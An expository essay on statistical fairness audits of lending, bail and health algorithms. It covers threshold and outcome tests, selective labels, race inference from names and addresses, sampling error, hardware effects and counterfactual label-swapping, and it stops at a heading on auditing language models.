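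This conclusion depends on how the teacher arrived at those grades. If the teacher had misjudged 10% of the A papers and recognised 80% of the B papers in both sections, 16 of the 17 Bs in the second section would have been correct, or 94%. For only 80% of the Bs to be correct in both sections, either the second section's A papers must look weaker or the teacher must grade that section more harshly. The student has no complaint about unequal treatment in the first case, but in the second, the same paper would have had a better chance in the other section. Equal success rates therefore don't prove that the grading was fair, which depends on whether the teacher applied the same standard to both sections. Long would probably accept this, since he holds that fairness depends on appropriate thresholds.

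Long accepts that thresholds may sometimes differ between groups. For example, a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants may be justified if detention does more harm to them and their communities. But that reason depends on the harm, not on the base rates. Equalising the false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants even if a high COMPAS score led to a cash payment instead of detention.

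### The case for equal chances given the outcome

Hardt and colleagues start with the people a system misjudges. The example lender refuses 24% of applicants from B who would repay, compared with 4.3% of those from A. B's good payers have done nothing to deserve this difference. Under equal opportunity, the lender must remove the gap, and if it does so by approving more of B's applicants, it bears the cost of the extra defaults. It can reduce that cost by finding better ways to identify good payers, which the applicants cannot do.

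Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use a similar standard in their study of New York bail judges. They measure discrimination by comparing release rates between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. By this standard, a judge who uses race to predict misconduct accurately and applies the same threshold to both groups can still discriminate.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a position between the two camps. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to treat people. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In Broward County, COMPAS produced more false positives than false negatives for Black defendants (805 to 532) but fewer for white defendants (349 to 461). Hellman considers such a difference a reason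 to suspect unfairness, such as biased data, but not unfair in itself.

The example lender would also look suspicious by this measure. It makes 230 bad loans in A for every 30 good payers it refuses, compared with 220 for every 120 in B. An investigator would find the same threshold for both groups and an accurate score, and then have to ask why B's applicants have weaker files. Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, which may need to use race to determine which other facts are informative. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

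### What each criterion would require of the lender

The next table shows how the example lender could meet each criterion by refusing some applicants it now approves. In each pair of percentages, A's rate comes first and B's second.

| Criterion met | Additional refusals | Decision rates | Success rates | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.5 | None | 90%, 60% | 74%, 63% | 96%, 76% | 77%, 44% |
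| Demographic parity | From A: all 200 at 0.5 and 100 of 300 at 0.7 | 60%, 60% | 83%, 63% | 71%, 76% | 33%, 44% |
| Predictive parity | From B: 273 of 300 at 0.5 | 90%, 33% | 74%, 74% | 96%, 49% | 77%, 17% |
| Equal opportunity | From A: all 200 at 0.5 and 54 of 300 at 0.7 | 65%, 60% | 82%, 63% | 76%, 76% | 38%, 44% |
| Equalised odds | From A: 136 of 200 at 0.5 and 100 of 300 at 0.7 | 66%, 60% | 80%, 63% | 76%, 76% | 44%, 44% |

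In every row after the first, the lender refuses people from one group while lending to people from the other who are equally likely to repay. The people refused are from B, the group with the lower base rate, under predictive parity, and from A under the other criteria. The lender could instead meet equal opportunity by approving more of B's applicants, but it would have to lend to 329 of the 400 with a 0.3 chance of repaying, and about 230 of those 329 would default.

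Equalised odds also makes the lender's decisions about A less accurate. The lender could approve 76% of A's good payers while approving only 38% of the bad ones, but it has to approve 44% of the bad ones to match B. It therefore uses lotteries to turn away some applicants at 0.7 and lend to some at 0.5. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to predict.

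"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimates how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness criteria, using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, the lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. But among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify under the single cut-off than white or Asian people.

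In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure departure from a single threshold as the share of people whose decision would change. For the example lender, this share ranges from 12% under equalised odds to 15% under demographic parity. In their experiments, it often rose when they enforced group criteria more strictly. The measure treats the single threshold as ideal, so this rise is to be expected and cannot show whether the single threshold or the group criteria are right.

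### Where the disagreement lies

The two camps disagree partly about incentives. Hardt and colleagues expect their criteria to encourage lenders to collect better information about groups they judge poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates can differ even when the information is equally good. Their own model of violent rearrest ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, with accuracy of 76% and 75%, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by making the scores for Black defendants less informative, which reduced ranking accuracy for that group to 57%. This objection is strongest against rules that compare only false positive rates, because the less informative scores also lowered the share of reoffenders who scored above the threshold, so checking both error rates might expose the manipulation.

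False positive rates can also improve when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose 500 defendants from a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 200 of them, so the false positive rate is 40%. Prosecutors then start charging members of the group with minor drug offences, which brings in another 500 people who would not reoffend. If the court releases all the new defendants, the rate falls to 20%, although nobody is better off and 500 more people face charges.

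A deeper disagreement is about what the decision maker can fairly be expected to know. B's 120 refused good payers had the same scores as 280 people who would have defaulted, and the lender could not tell them apart. Those who favour a single threshold conclude that the lender treated all 400 correctly. Those who favour equal chances point out that the lender chose what information to collect, and that the resulting mistakes fall more heavily on B's good payers. This second argument is strong if better information is cheaply available. Otherwise, the lender can equalise the chances only by treating people with the same prospects differently.

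Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. For the example lender, that would mean measuring how a loan or a default affects an applicant's life, which none of the rates does.

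Hardt and colleagues also show that the statistics can be identical in situations that differ in important ways. They describe two situations in which the most accurate score has exactly the same relationship to group membership and outcomes. In one, the score relies on a trait that only marks group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and also differs between the groups. Many people would object to the first score but not the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept an accurate score with a single threshold in both situations, although it fails equalised odds in both. To tell the two situations apart, an auditor would have to find out what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

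## What if outcomes or group membership are missing or wrong?

The example lender never learns that 120 of the 400 group B applicants it refused would have repaid, because it observes repayment only on the loans it makes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects judges, who find out whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if they release that defendant.

Selective labels don't affect the decision rate or the success rate, but they prevent an auditor from directly calculating the true and false positive rates, which are needed to check equalised odds.

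*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two ways to proceed. The naive one uses only people with known outcomes. Suppose the example lender is considering raising the threshold to 0.7 for everyone, and an auditor uses past borrowers to estimate the new true positive rates. Of the borrowers who repaid, the new rule would approve 570 of 670 from A (85.1%) and 230 of 380 from B (60.5%), a gap of 24.5 points. The true rates, which also count refused applicants who would have repaid, are 570 of 700 (81.4%) and 230 of 500 (46.0%), a gap of 35.4 points. The naive estimate of the gap is too small because the lender refused more people from B who would have repaid.

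The other way is to predict the missing outcomes with a model. This works only if the records contain the information the lender used to decide. If the auditor again has data on income but not payment history, the model gives every refused applicant a 0.5 chance of repaying. The auditor then estimates that 200 of B's refused applicants would have repaid, when the true number is 120, and so underestimates the lender's current true positive rate for B (66% instead of 76%).

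### Extrapolating from lenient judges

The auditor doesn't actually need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. If $d$ is a group's decision rate, $q$ its success rate and $b$ its base rate, then

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{d\,q}{b}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{d\,(1-q)}{1-b}.$$

The only missing quantity is the base rate, $b$. In a study of New York City bail judges, Arnold and colleagues estimated it from differences between judges. If a judge released everyone, the base rate among that judge's defendants could be observed, and if courts assigned cases almost at random, it would apply to other judges' defendants too. No judge is that lenient, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

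Suppose the example lender's applicants go at random to one of two loan officers, whose thresholds are 0.7 and 0.5. The strict officer lends to 30% of B's applicants, and 76.7% of those borrowers repay. The lenient officer lends to 60%, and 63.3% repay. Extending a straight line through these two points to a lending rate of 100% gives a base rate of 45.6%, but the true figure is 50%. For group A, the same method gives 71.0%, which is close to the true 70%, because the lenient officer already lends to 90% of A's applicants. The extrapolation is less reliable for the group that gets fewer loans.

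The New York data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Misconduct means missing a court date or being rearrested before trial. The table shows the calculation with the unadjusted rates.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released, with no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, with misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Estimated misconduct rate if judges released everyone | 34.6% | 43.6% |
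| Release rate among those who would commit no misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |

Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, judges released white defendants more often, by about 4 points at one level of potential and 6 at the other. Weighted by how common misconduct is, the average gap is 4.7 points, compared with a raw gap of 7.2. After adjusting for the court and time of each hearing, Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 points before accounting for misconduct potential and 4.2 after, so 62% remained. When they extended the trend in other ways, 79% remained.

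Whether there is a gap depends little on the extrapolation. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the gap would disappear only if 51.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. That is close to the highest possible figure, 53.6%, which assumes that every detained Black defendant would have done so. Unlike the marginal outcome test used in Philadelphia and Miami, the method does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a strict judge would release.

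However, the remaining gap is not evidence of different thresholds. The example lender applies one threshold to everyone, yet its approval rates differ by 20 points among people who would repay and by 33 points among people who would default. The weighted average is 25 points, so most of the raw 30-point gap remains. To separate the causes in New York, Arnold and colleagues had to add a model of judges' preferences and skill at predicting misconduct. They found evidence that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed.

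### An algorithm trained on released defendants

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same approach to an algorithm they built from the New York records. The algorithm predicted misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or sex. They set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released.

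The algorithm recommended release at a rate about 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with equal potential for misconduct. That was about three-quarters of the raw gap in its recommendations, and larger than the 4.2 points estimated for the judges. Most of the algorithm's 8-point gap came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The paper's estimates imply that the algorithm recommended release for about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so an audit that checked only for equal opportunity might have found no disparity.

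Selective labels made little difference here. Using only released defendants would have underestimated the gap by 1.2 points. But New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, and the error could be much larger for a lender that refuses most applicants.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, offer a way to correct such algorithms. It applies most simply to a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If $\beta_k$ is the weight on input $k$, and $\Gamma_k$ is the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential, the gap in scores is

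$$\Delta = \sum_k \beta_k\,\Gamma_k.$$

Suppose a score adds 2 points for each prior conviction, and Black defendants have on average 0.5 more convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of past policing. This input raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 1 point. The method subtracts 0.5 from every Black defendant's count, adjusts the other inputs in the same way, and recalculates the weights. The researchers again use the trend across judges to estimate each $\Gamma_k$, because misconduct potential is unknown for detained defendants.

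In a 2024 draft of the paper, Arnold and colleagues report that a conventional score with 12 inputs was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with equal potential. Their method removed this gap and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%, which they call a rare "free lunch". But the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap increased the error slightly.

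The correction also worsens calibration. When base rates differ between groups, a single cut-off on the corrected score will generally mean a different threshold on the true probability for each group. The method also uses race explicitly, and the researchers consider its legal standing unclear.

### When the records of success are wrong

Even recorded outcomes may be inaccurate. Arrests, for example, are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. Arnold and colleagues accept that over-policing of Black neighbourhoods could explain some of the difference in misconduct they measure.

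An error of this kind can both create a double standard and hide it. Suppose the example lender's staff wrongly record 10% of B's repaid loans as defaults, perhaps because they give up sooner on B's late payers. The lender trains a score on these records and uses a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone. Applicants from B with a true repayment probability of 0.5 now score 0.45, so the lender refuses them while accepting applicants from A with the same probability. Applicants from B with a true probability of 0.7 score 0.63 and get loans, so B's threshold has risen to 0.7.

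With correct outcomes, the robust outcome test would detect this. The lender approves 30% of B and 90% of A, and 76.7% of B's borrowers repay, compared with 74.4% of A's. But the auditor's data show only 207 of B's 300 loans as repaid, or 69%. The robust test is therefore inconclusive, and a plain outcome test would suggest that A faced the higher threshold. A calibration check doesn't help either, because 63% of B's borrowers with a score of 0.63 appear to have repaid. Any method that relies on the recorded outcomes, including a marginal outcome test, has the same weakness.

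An auditor who suspects such an error needs a second measure of success that the decision maker's staff did not produce. For loans, that might be the borrowers' own payment receipts.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

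The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. Doctors individually considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

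Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score, as a marginal outcome test does at the cut-off. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. If the hospital had selected people by health instead, the Black share of the patients it automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of diagnosed conditions could be too low for people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also checked laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood pressure. These also showed that Black patients with the same score were sicker. An auditor who had compared only predicted and actual costs would have missed this difference in health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the algorithm.

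The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own national data for more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions. This reduced one measure of the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The case has become a standard example of label bias, which means using a biased stand-in for what an algorithm should predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check for it at the design stage. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the numbers come from one algorithm at one hospital, so they may not apply elsewhere.

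### Inferring race from names and addresses

Group membership can be as hard to obtain as outcomes. In the pymetrics study, the researchers excluded the many applicants who hadn't given their race. US law generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race except in mortgage lending, so regulators and lenders often infer it, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). US regulators used inferred race in several prominent cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether the method was reliable enough.

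BISG combines two sets of census figures. If $s$ is a person's surname and $g$ the area where they live, the probability that they belong to group $r$ is

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}.$$

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group's members who live in that area. The denominator makes the probabilities for all groups add up to 1. For a person with the surname Diaz in one California postcode, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

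The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where they live. Relatives who live near each other violate this assumption. The census figures are also incomplete. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname lists omit many of their rarer names.

Correct probabilities would not settle the matter, because the auditor still has to turn them into a decision rate for each group. Suppose that BISG divides the example lender's 2,000 applicants between two districts. Each of the 1,000 applicants in the east has an 80% chance of belonging to B, and each of the 1,000 in the west has a 20% chance. The lender approves 90% of A and 60% of B in both districts, which comes to 660 people in the east and 840 in the west. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group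 could estimate the gap in three ways:

- Assign everyone to their likelier group. Everyone in the east counts as B and everyone in the west as A, so the approval rates are 66% and 84%.
- Count people fractionally, so that each eastern applicant is 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A. The approval rates are then 69.6% for B and 80.4% for A.
- Run a regression of approvals on the probability of belonging to B. Approvals fall by 18 points as this probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which implies a fall of 30 points between 0 and 1.

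The table compares these estimates with those for another lender, which ignores group membership but approves 60% of applicants in the east and 90% in the west.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Likelier group | Fractional count | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 30 points | 18 | 10.8 | 30 |
| District | 18 points | 30 | 18 | 50 |

The fractional count is right if group membership makes no difference to approval among people with the same name and address. The regression is right if names and addresses make no difference to approval among people in the same group. Assigning everyone to their more likely group errs in opposite directions for the two lenders.

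McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, argue that the fractional count often understates disparities, because race usually affects outcomes in ways that names and addresses don't capture. In small-business lending, for example, a fractional count based on BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, while one based on race inferred from photographs gave 2.3.

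The error can also inflate a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied car insurance prices for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include the race they reported. The researchers used first names, surnames and addresses to assign each person to the most likely group, which put about a third of Black voters in the white group. The estimated gap in monthly premiums between Black and white voters was $3.42, compared with $2.66 using reported race. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the Black voters who were classified correctly tended to live in different areas from those who were misclassified. Premiums in this data set depended only on postcode, age and sex, so the insurers resembled the lender in the second row of the table. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the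 estimated gaps were slightly too small.

McCartan and colleagues' BIRDiE method uses surnames and accounts for location separately. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. This assumption would suit a lender whose approvals vary by district, but not one whose staff react to the names themselves. They tested the method on party registration in North Carolina, where the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular estimate based on BISG was 24.1 points, and BIRDiE's was 48.5.

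Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, proved that simpler regressions also give the right answer in large samples under similar assumptions. To make those assumptions more plausible, they dropped addresses and adjusted the starting probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgages, their approach reduced the typical error in the impact ratio for Black applicants from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The test changed the starting probabilities and the estimator together, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the regression. Two of the three researchers work only for Stratyfy, a software company.

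Xin and colleagues show that estimates of disparity can be biased even when most guesses about race are right. *ℓBISG* (2026) improves the probabilities by using separate name lists for particular groups, but more accurate guesses would help less than one might expect. An auditor who won't assume that names or addresses are irrelevant can often give only a range for the disparity.

How errors in group membership affect the robust outcome test depends on the kind of error. If there are two groups and the errors are unrelated to decisions and outcomes, they shrink the gaps in decision rates and success rates without changing their direction. The main danger is then that a real double standard becomes hard to distinguish from chance. Errors that depend on neighbourhood can reverse the direction of a gap and so change the test's result.

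### Small groups and large margins of error

Even complete and accurate records leave sampling error. For a difference between two success rates, $q_A$ and $q_B$, based on $n_A$ and $n_B$ loans, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_A(1-q_A)}{n_A} + \frac{q_B(1-q_B)}{n_B}}.$$

For the example lender, this is 2.4 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on each side of the observed 11-point gap, from 6 to 16 points.

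Now suppose the auditor looks only at women over 60, who make up a twentieth of each group and have the same approval and repayment rates as the rest of their group. There are 45 loans to A and 30 to B, and the standard error rises to 10.9 points. The range for the repayment gap is roughly −10 to 33 points, so the auditor can't tell which group repays more often. The approval gap is still clear, at 30 points with a margin of about 16, because it is larger and its calculation includes refused applicants as well as borrowers. When an auditor examines intersections such as older women or Black men, the outcome test will often be the first part of the audit to become inconclusive.

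Combining small groups avoids this but can hide gaps, as pooling did in the hiring data. If an audit examines every intersection separately, the largest of the many gaps it finds is probably partly due to chance.

The number of records an auditor needs also depends on how close the true figure is to the limit. Suppose that approval rates are near 50% and the limit is a gap of 5 points. The auditor then needs about 200 applicants from each group to show that a true gap of 15 points exceeds the limit, but about 20,000 from each to show that a true gap of 6 points does.

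Access to a model's scores can reduce these numbers. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor checks records one at a time until the evidence is strong enough. For one model, this took an average of 2,349 records when the auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions, but 708 with the model's raw numerical outputs. The records must also include group membership. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends that auditors who lack some of this data report how much their results would have varied even with complete data, so that readers can judge whether the missing data changed the conclusion.

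### The same model on different hardware

The same trained algorithm can also make different decisions depending on the hardware and software it runs on, because these affect how numbers are rounded during calculations. A score just above a cut-off on one machine can fall just below it on another.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how computing settings affect audits when the model, records and cut-off stay the same, using public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Switching a small language model to a faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 of its 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Of the people whose decisions changed on either processor, only 38% had them change on both. None of the main pass-or-fail verdicts changed, but when the researchers weighted the survey data, one gap moved from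 4.999 to 5.01 percentage points, crossing the 5-point limit.

Companies often save money by running models with 8-bit numbers, which also rounds the model's stored weights. This had larger effects in a test where a language model with 24 billion parameters predicted which people in a survey had jobs, as a stand-in for a selection decision. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the model's selection rates for men and women differed by 5.7 percentage points, so it failed a 5-point limit. In an 8-bit version, the gap was 4.2 points, and the model passed both that limit and the equalised odds test, which it had also failed in 32-bit.

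The 8-bit version was not necessarily fairer. It selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the original, the gap in selection rates was 5.4 points and it failed again. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed in any of their tests. At the cut-offs they had fixed in advance, the only pass-or-fail verdicts that changed were already uncertain because of sampling error. An auditor who reported a margin of error would have warned readers not to rely on them.

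Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors list the hardware and software settings a company may use, test the model under each of them, and report the range of results separately from the sampling error. They want the auditor to make this list before seeing any scores, because a company that chose its own settings could pick ones under which the model passes.

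## Does a double standard in the rates prove disparate treatment?

Suppose an auditor has plenty of complete and accurate records. The example lender approves 90% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's, and 74.4% of A's borrowers repay, compared with 76.7% of B's. The robust outcome test correctly finds a double standard against B. But at least three lenders with very different motives would produce exactly these rates.

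The first lender tells its staff to accept members of A with at least a 0.5 chance of repaying but to require 0.7 from members of B.

The second lender uses the same formula for all applicants, without asking their group, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. The formula deducts 0.2 from applicants who bank with a credit union, because the managers mistakenly believe these customers are less reliable. All of B's applicants use credit unions and none of A's do, so A's scores are accurate and every score in B is 0.2 too low. The lender therefore refuses B's 300 applicants with a true probability of 0.5 and lends to those at 0.7 and 0.9, just as the first lender does.

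The third lender uses the same formula, but its managers know that credit-union customers are reliable. They added the deduction to keep B out.

In US law, the first and third lenders commit disparate treatment, because they set out to treat B's applicants worse. The second lender's mistake is at most disparate impact. An auditor can't tell the three apart by comparing outcomes, since they lend to the same people. Even a marginal outcome test gives the same result for all three, with B's marginal borrowers repaying at a rate of 70%. To find the cause, the auditor has to examine how each lender reaches its decisions.

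### Returns on 80,000 automated loans

Real inputs rarely match group membership so closely, but a formula's estimates can still be wrong for a whole group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a large American online platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and about 125,000 applications from later years. Unusually for outside researchers, they also had every variable in the platform's risk model. The platform had inferred borrowers' race with BISG and their sex from first names.

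The researchers compared the returns on loans to each group. They rejected default rates because of infra-marginality, which can make these rates differ between groups even under a single threshold. Returns avoid the problem if the lender adjusts the interest rate to each borrower's risk. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and loses everything when a borrower defaults. If $p$ is the chance of repayment and $i$ the interest rate, it needs

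$$p\,(1+i) = 1.08.$$

To earn 8% on its loans, a lender will charge 12.5% to borrowers with a 0.96 chance of repaying and 20% to those with a 0.90 chance. The riskier borrowers default more often, but both kinds of loan earn the same return. If the lender mistakes the safer borrowers for the riskier ones and charges them 20%, it will earn 15.2% on their loans. An unusually high return on a group's loans therefore suggests that the group paid too much for its risk.

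To measure returns on loans with monthly payments, Coots and colleagues pooled each group's loans and calculated the internal rate of return. This is the rate $r$ at which

$$P = \sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $P$ is the amount lent and $C_t$ is what the group paid back in month $t$. They then converted it to an annual rate.

Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. Relative to their risk, then, Black borrowers got cheaper loans than the other three groups, and men got cheaper loans than women.

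One possible explanation is that the platform did this on purpose because it dislikes risk. It sets a target return for each loan, and the target rises with the share of the loan it expects to lose:

$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t - R_t).$$

Here $P_0$ is the original loan, $f(t)$ is the chance of default in month $t$, $P_t$ is what the borrower would still owe, and $R_t$ is what the lender would recover. For example, if a $10,000 loan has a 10% chance of default when the borrower owes $6,000, and the lender would recover $1,000, the expected loss is 5%. The platform's average target returns for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. If these borrowers had been especially safe, it would have aimed for lower returns on their loans. With accurate prices, their loans should have been slightly more profitable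 than other people's.

Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. Coots and colleagues estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained. The estimate involves some extrapolation, because they applied a model of funded loans to people who turned their offers down.

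### The error, and why the lender cannot simply correct it

The most likely cause is miscalibration. The platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Their model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was accurate for men and slightly overestimated how often women would default.

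The researchers' model may not make the same errors as the platform's own, but interest rates provide a second check. Loans with the same rate should have about the same estimated risk. At any rate, whatever its level, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. An outside auditor could repeat this check on other lenders without seeing their models.

Nobody knows exactly what the inputs miss. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income and credit record may differ in whether friends or family can help them through a bad month. Yinger's explanation for mortgage defaults in the 1990s was similar. Timing could also matter, because borrowers repaid these loans partly during the pandemic, which a lender setting prices in 2019 could not have allowed for.

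Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected its calibration for every group but barely changed how well it ranked borrowers. The chance that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. A lender that monitored only ranking accuracy would have had little reason to notice a problem. With the corrected model, the approval rate would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

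But a lender that used this model would be setting terms by race and sex, which US lending law prohibits. The platform must therefore either ignore race and sex and charge equally risky people different prices, or commit disparate treatment to charge them the same price. Better inputs might remove the conflict, but the researchers don't know which ones would or whether a lender could collect them.

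The audit covers prices but not approvals, so it could miss a lender that rejected some Black applicants at random and offered fair terms to the rest. That lender's returns would look the same for every group. The inferred race data may also have made the gaps look smaller than they are.

### Changing only the group label

A more direct way to look for disparate treatment is to submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group. If $d(x, g)$ is the decision on file $x$ for a member of group $g$, the auditor looks for files where

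$$d(x, A) \ne d(x, B).$$

According to the EEOC's complaint against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, its software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2020, a rejected applicant applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise the same details, and got an interview. The company later settled the case, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes as the agency's first over automated rejection.

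The table compares this test with the robust outcome test for four versions of the example lender. In each pair of percentages, A's rate comes first.

| How the lender decides | Approved | Repaid | Robust outcome test | Does changing the label change any decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires 0.5 from A and 0.7 from B | 90%, 30% | 74.4%, 76.7% | against B | yes |
| Deducts 0.2 for using a credit union, then requires 0.5 | 90%, 30% | 74.4%, 76.7% | against B | no |
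| Requires 0.3 from A and 0.5 from B | 100%, 60% | 70.0%, 63.3% | no verdict | yes |
| Uses group to estimate risk accurately, then requires 0.5 | 90%, 60% | 74.4%, 63.3% | no verdict | yes |

The first two lenders have the same rates, but they differ in whether an applicant's group label can affect the decision. The first lender gives a loan to an applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying if the applicant is labeled A, but not if the same applicant is labeled B. The second lender's formula doesn't use the label, so changing it cannot change the decision.

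In the third row, changing the label reveals a double standard that doesn't show in the rates because A's applicants are so much stronger. The fourth lender applies the same threshold to both groups but uses group membership to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying. For example, it might know that a recent change of job means a 0.5 chance of repaying for members of A and 0.3 for members of B. Its use of group membership doesn't show in the rates, but an applicant who has just changed jobs will get a different decision under a different label, which is still disparate treatment in law.

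The test requires no repayment records and no assumption about how risk varies within each group. But the auditor must be able to submit applications, and the results for invented files may not show how often the problem affects real applicants. Any formula that does not use group membership will also pass the test, for the same reason that a regression on all of a formula's inputs finds no effect of group. The third lender in the opening example would pass, even though its managers chose the credit-union deduction to exclude B.

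Barach tries to close this gap by changing the proxies as well as the label. If $s(x)$ is an applicant's score and $x'$ is the same file with every suspected proxy set to the value typical of the favoured group, the shift is

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x').$$

The method flags an applicant when the change moves their score across the cut-off. If the auditor treated credit-union membership as a proxy, all of B's scores would rise by 0.2, and the method would flag the 300 applicants who have a 0.5 chance of repaying. The auditor could then identify these applicants by name, which is impossible from group rates alone.

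On census income data, which stood in for hiring records, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55% of the people harmed. Reviewing 5% chosen by group membership would have found 6% of them. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method counts people as harmed only if changing the proxies would change their result, so the count depends on which inputs the auditor lists as proxies. Correcting the flagged decisions also left a gap in selection rates large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, because inputs that Barach had classed as merit were correlated with group membership.

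### Audits of language models

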